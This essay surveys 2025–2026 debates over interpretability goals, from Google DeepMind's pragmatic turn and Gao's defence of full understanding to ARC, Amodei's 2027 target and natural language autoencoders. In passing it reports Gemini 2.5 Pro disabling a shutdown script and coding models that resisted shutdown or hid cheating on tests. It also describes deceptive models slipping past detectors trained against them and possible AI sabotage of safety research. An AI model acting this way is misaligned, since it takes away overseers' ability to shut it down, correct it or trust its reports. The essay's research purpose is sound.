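Nanda (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote that the field's core hypothesis is that models learn algorithms people can comprehend. By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had stopped aiming for full reverse engineering, a researcher at OpenAI had published a defence of that goal, and other groups were working on methods that don't need a person to understand the whole network.

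Public statements show what researchers concluded and which reasons they give. These statements are weaker evidence about the networks themselves, since a group can also change its goals because of its employer or its deadlines. Nanda's team denies that it had to prove its usefulness to Google.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had moved from "ambitious" interpretability, meaning full reverse engineering, to a "pragmatic" kind. In a talk at the time, Nanda said the field had fixed on a narrow idea of how it could help, namely understanding a model so fully that researchers could say for sure it contained no deception. The team therefore gave up on both complete explanation and ruling out deception.

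Under the new method, a project starts from a long-term aim, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from acting differently when people test them. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that should track progress towards the aim. In this case, they take a model that behaves differently when tested and try to suppress the difference. They start with the simplest tools, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and build new ones only if those fail.

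One of the team's own investigations used only the simplest tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and learned partway through that it would be shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resist even with this clarification, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

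The team gives two kinds of reasons for the change. The first is disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team worked on for much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity, but nobody could say how useful it was to reduce the error without eliminating it. The second is that models have become more interesting to study. They now show behaviour that researchers could once only speculate about, such as test awareness, and researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model to check whether a method finds it.

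A commenter on the announcement objected that nobody can foresee the use of the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin planning only work that would be useful within ten years. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they think too many researchers already do it. They recommend that anyone exploring out of curiosity stop after about two weeks to look for a result that an experiment can test.

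One case in the announcement supports the objection. Researchers working with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is. They had nothing to measure until they found a direction in the model's activity that seems to represent it. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project, although the team allows extensions.

### How much the heuristics had to do with it

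The team gives these examples of what stands in the way of reverse engineering:

- Networks store features in superposition, sometimes across several layers.
- Models increasingly work through long sampled texts, conversations and calls to other software, which makes the whole computation much more complicated than one forward pass.
- Sparse autoencoders leave a significant part of a model's activity unexplained, and this error shows no sign of disappearing.
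- Because of self-repair, switching off a part doesn't give clean information about what it did.
- Inherently readable models show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable systems.

Wide collections of heuristics appear in a footnote rather than on this list. The footnote describes networks as having some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". The team believes its successes came from studying the legible structure and that the field has made little progress on the rest. But it says this view is "not a crux" for the change of strategy, so it would presumably have changed course anyway.

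Evidence that networks are bags of heuristics therefore explains at most part of Google DeepMind's change of goals. Two of the listed obstacles may still result from a long tail of minor rules. Larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, as we would expect if there were always more minor rules to find. Self-repair is also easier to understand if several mechanisms can do the same job.

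Nanda connected heuristics more closely to the difficulty of fully understanding a model in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025 and released that September. His example was a model answering which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model looks up the fact, but it probably also has a rule that the word "Jordan" makes "basketball" more likely, another that basketball is a common answer to questions about sport, and another that the answer should be in English. Nanda said that anyone claiming to have fully understood something would need to understand "all of these heuristics". He compared this to knowing someone so well that you could tell they were talking 1 per cent faster because they had slept half an hour less.

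This claim is in one way stronger than the pessimistic argument, because Nanda was talking about a single answer to an easy question rather than everything a network computes. Still, the heuristics were one of several difficulties he mentioned. Others were that researchers often don't know what to look for and usually have no independent way to check whether a model believes what it says. He also said that deception might have no clear signal of its own and instead emerge from many simple heuristics, in which case a detector that looks for one signal could miss it.

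In the same interview, Nanda accepted part of the hopeful argument. He told the host, Wiblin, that a model with 100 layers can take at most about 100 logical steps before it has to write a word, and that 5 or 10 is more realistic because models use their layers inefficiently. These steps are much larger than the elementary operations in the depth formulas. He concluded that a model would find it hard to hide its thoughts from a detector in its early layers, because it would have little time to work out that someone might be watching. This is a reason to expect monitoring to be useful, though he did not take it as a guarantee.

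### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's study of sparse transformers, defended the older goal a few days after the announcement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal opinion piece, he compares current methods to finding a fault in a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, and the programmer may put the pieces together wrongly. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly, and often reveals that the programmer had made false assumptions. Gao thinks full understanding would help in the same way with questions that can't be answered from behaviour alone, such as whether a model is scheming.

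Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from current models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working at any time, but researchers who know why a method works can judge whether it will still work on a new design. He says that many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

He also disputes that ambitious work has no good measure of progress. For features, he proposes writing an explanation of when each feature is active, using the explanation to predict the feature's activity, and running the model with the predictions in place of the real values. If the explanations are good, the model should perform as well as before. For circuits, he proposes causal scrubbing, which replaces each part's activity with its activity on other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make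 no difference if the explanation is right.

Every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures in Gao's field, so researchers use weaker ones. His own study, for example, replaced everything outside a circuit with averages over all the training text, which is still stricter than using averages over prompts for the same task. Gao sees the zeros as room for progress. They also show how far the field is from its goal, and researchers can't tell from a score of zero whether they are getting closer.

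He suggests an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as a milestone that could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Nobody appears to have announced such a model by early December 2026. The nearest attempt may be Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a model a little over half the size of GPT-1, but the decomposition does not yet explain the whole model.

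### What a person can hold in mind

One commenter on Gao's post considered three possible meanings of full understanding. One is that a person can answer any question about the AI without delegating to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because an AI absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold.

A weaker version would let the person look up the relevant parts of the network for each question. But to be certain of an answer, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Even a narrow question raises the same difficulty as ruling out hidden planning.

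In the last version, the goal is only to get answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now sees self-repair and attention heads that work against the correct answer as practical obstacles. They also wondered why anyone would still call such a limited goal ambitious. Even so, the commenter wants most of this research to continue and thinks much of it is more likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

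This reply is convincing about what one person can know, but less so as an argument against complete explanations in general, because a computer could store the details and a person could check the method that uses them.

Another commenter defended Gao by pointing out what happens when developers act on a partial signal. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models are deceptive, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those with no false alarms. If the developer discards every flagged model, about 9 per cent of the remaining models are deceptive. But if the developer also trains models to avoid being flagged, they may learn forms of deception that the detector misses. If it then catches only 20 per cent of the deceptive models, 44 per cent of the remaining models are deceptive, even though the detector flags fewer models than before.

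There is evidence that this can happen. Nanda described an experiment by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI, who found models that cheated on programming tests and wrote in their chain of thought that they were doing so. When the researchers trained the chain of thought to look better, the models still cheated often but no longer mentioned it. The commenter hopes that full understanding would let developers find and fix the cause of the problem, and that it might be harder to fool. Nobody can test this part of the argument yet, because nobody has a fully understood model to train.

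The danger is greatest for groups that want to use interpretability during training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to see what a model would learn from each piece of data and then change what it learns. This doesn't have to reward the model for fooling a detector. In a project that Google DeepMind describes, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang removed the directions for unwanted concepts from a model's activity while training it. This prevented emergent misalignment without changing the data. But a model might still learn to represent the same concept in another way, so developers would need an independent check.

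### Studying larger patterns instead

Months before this exchange, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made a similar objection about detail in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't try to predict by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, more than a billion times smaller. If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably be much smaller.

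Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a shorter explanation leaves out unusual cases, which may follow no simple rule and are often the dangerous ones. Of the public statements considered here, theirs comes closest to the pessimistic argument. It appeared seven months before Google DeepMind's announcement and relies on a record of disappointing results rather than on the studies of Othello or arithmetic. In one example, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that seemed to do a single task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

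Their alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to broad traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. They report that it has made models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and made them unlearn dangerous knowledge.

The argument about unusual cases also counts against this alternative. A single pattern for honesty is a much shorter description than a list of circuits, so it should miss even more exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that they judge the method by whether it changes behaviour, but then they need tests that include the exceptions. Nanda also doubts that unlearning in general removes knowledge. He thinks it usually adds something that suppresses the knowledge, and that an attacker can undo this more easily than reteach the knowledge to the model.

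Nanda replies to the objection about levels by saying that nobody can know in advance which level will be useful. Cells are tiny compared with a body, but many cancer treatments depend on knowing how cells work. The levels also overlap in practice, since Feucht and colleagues found their groups of addition neurons by starting from a larger pattern.

### Leaving the details to a computer

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responded to the difficulty of explaining networks in detail by dropping the requirement that a person understand the explanation. When it released AlgZoo in January 2026, ARC referred to the debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability and described its own approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". It wants an algorithm that uses all the structure in a network to estimate any quantity of interest, such as the probability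 of a rare failure. It analyzed small networks by hand mainly as a warm-up for that goal.

A large number of rules is less of a problem for this approach, as long as their interactions are manageable. ARC can also compare its estimates with measured results on ordinary inputs, which is a clearer test than most interpretability research has. This test doesn't work for the very rare failures ARC cares most about.

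ARC criticizes the ambitious side of the field for preferring partial explanations of huge models to full explanations of slightly complex ones. It thinks researchers probably won't be able to fully understand a language model until they find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand. As of December 2026, ARC's 432-parameter network remains unsolved, so by that standard researchers are still far from fully understanding a language model.

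### Anthropic's target for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-term goal to a brain scan that would have a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having a sophisticated and reliable version within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), even for very advanced AI. The 2027 target is presumably an earlier, less complete stage.

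A scan like this doesn't need to explain everything, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized one. One person labelling a concept a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take more than 8,000 years to label a billion, so Anthropic has AI systems write the labels. Amodei also expected millions of circuits that interact in complex ways, and said the company was working on automating the search for them.

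As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it has met, changed or abandoned its target of finding most problems in models. It now regularly uses interpretability when it assesses new models, and the tools have found real problems, but these findings don't show what proportion of problems the tools miss. To measure that, Anthropic would need to test the tools on a large and varied set of models whose problems are known in advance, and show that planted problems resemble those that arise by accident.

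### Models that put internal activity into words

A newer strategy avoids listing the features at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary English. Two copies of the model work together. The verbalizer receives the list of numbers at one position in one layer and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair for getting close, which the researchers measure as

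variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h is the original list, ĥ is its reconstruction, and h̄ is the average of all the lists. If the average squared distance from the originals is 0.5 to h̄ and 0.15 to their reconstructions, the score is 0.7. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could earn this reward by inventing a private code, so the text doesn't have to be true or even readable. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text up to that position, then penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of those summaries (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

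The method helped Anthropic find out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had concluded that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They found the cause without knowing which of the model's rules detect a user's language.

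The descriptions can also be wrong. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king the text doesn't mention. Such errors usually fit the text's theme. A claim that recurs at several neighbouring positions is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important conclusions by other means. They can't check directly whether a model believes it is being tested, but their measure of this was higher on tests than on real conversations, and fell when they made the tests more realistic.

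*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay from 2026, argues that these tools don't provide understanding, because nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which part of the description. It also argues that they may be unsafe to rely on, because the verbalizer could describe reasoning that never took place, and it quotes the researchers' own warning about this. The first criticism is correct, since the tool explains one network that nobody fully understands by using two more. The second matters most for a monitor that works without human checks. An investigator can tolerate some false leads, as the Russian example shows, if there is another way to test them.

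Later studies have begun to test the method more strictly. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues used it to work out what further training had taught a model. The method could reveal the purpose of the training before the model had written anything, and it did better than a method that looked only at the model's outputs. But it did not match the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) introduces tests with known answers, such as identifying the native language of people who wrote essays in English. Knowing the native language may help a model predict the next word, but its training probably doesn't encourage it to mention such things.

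This approach is attractive if a model contains millions of rules, because nobody has to read them. The descriptions summarize what the rules have produced at one point in the computation. But a short description can't contain every detail, and the 20 to 40 per cent of the variation it fails to reproduce could include the effects of many minor rules.

### Letting AI do the analysis

AI agents could also take over the investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents the model from Anthropic's auditing game. Agents with the verbalizer found the cause of the misbehaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data. That removes one weakness of the original game, though the agents were still looking for a goal that someone had planted.

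Nanda gave two reasons to expect automation to help interpretability in particular. The research needs little computing power, so cheap AI labour should speed it up more than work that has to wait for chips. Many projects are also small and new, and in 2025 AI systems were better at writing new programs than at changing the huge ones companies use for training. Supporters of full reverse engineering also hope that AI labour could make it practical to list millions of rules.

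Automation would weaken the premise that nobody can compile and check such a list, but people might not be able to trust the result. Nanda pointed out that a misaligned AI might sabotage safety research, and that this is easier when the results depend on judgement. He hoped that if developers can confirm that one generation of AI is trustworthy, it can help them check the next, but he was not confident of this.

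### Comparing the goals

The three levels of goal were to explain one forward pass, one task or everything a network does. The groups fit onto that scale only roughly:

| Who | Main aim | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Answer specific safety questions | One pass or one task, in as much detail as the question needs |
| Gao | Understand small models completely, then larger ones | Everything |
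| ARC | Calculate how a network will behave | Everything, but without human understanding |
| Amodei | Detect most problems in a model | Many tasks, without a full explanation |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Measure and change broad traits | Many tasks, without individual circuits |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Describe internal activity in words | Parts of one pass |

The scale measures how much of a network's behaviour an explanation covers, but the groups also disagree about how detailed the explanation must be and who has to understand it. A long tail of heuristics most damages the hope that a person could understand everything. It matters less to Amodei and to Hendrycks and Hiscott, as long as dangerous tendencies have simple signs that work across many tasks. ARC cares more about how the rules interact than how many there are.

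A mathematician who commented on Gao's post suggested a possibility that the scale leaves out, in which researchers could divide all relevant inputs into small regions and find a good explanation for each, although no single explanation covers them all. We would expect roughly this from a bag of heuristics, in which different rules matter for different inputs. The explanations could be very useful for predicting behaviour inside the regions. Their safety value would depend on whether the regions cover every input that matters, and on what the network does near their borders, where several sets of rules are active at once.
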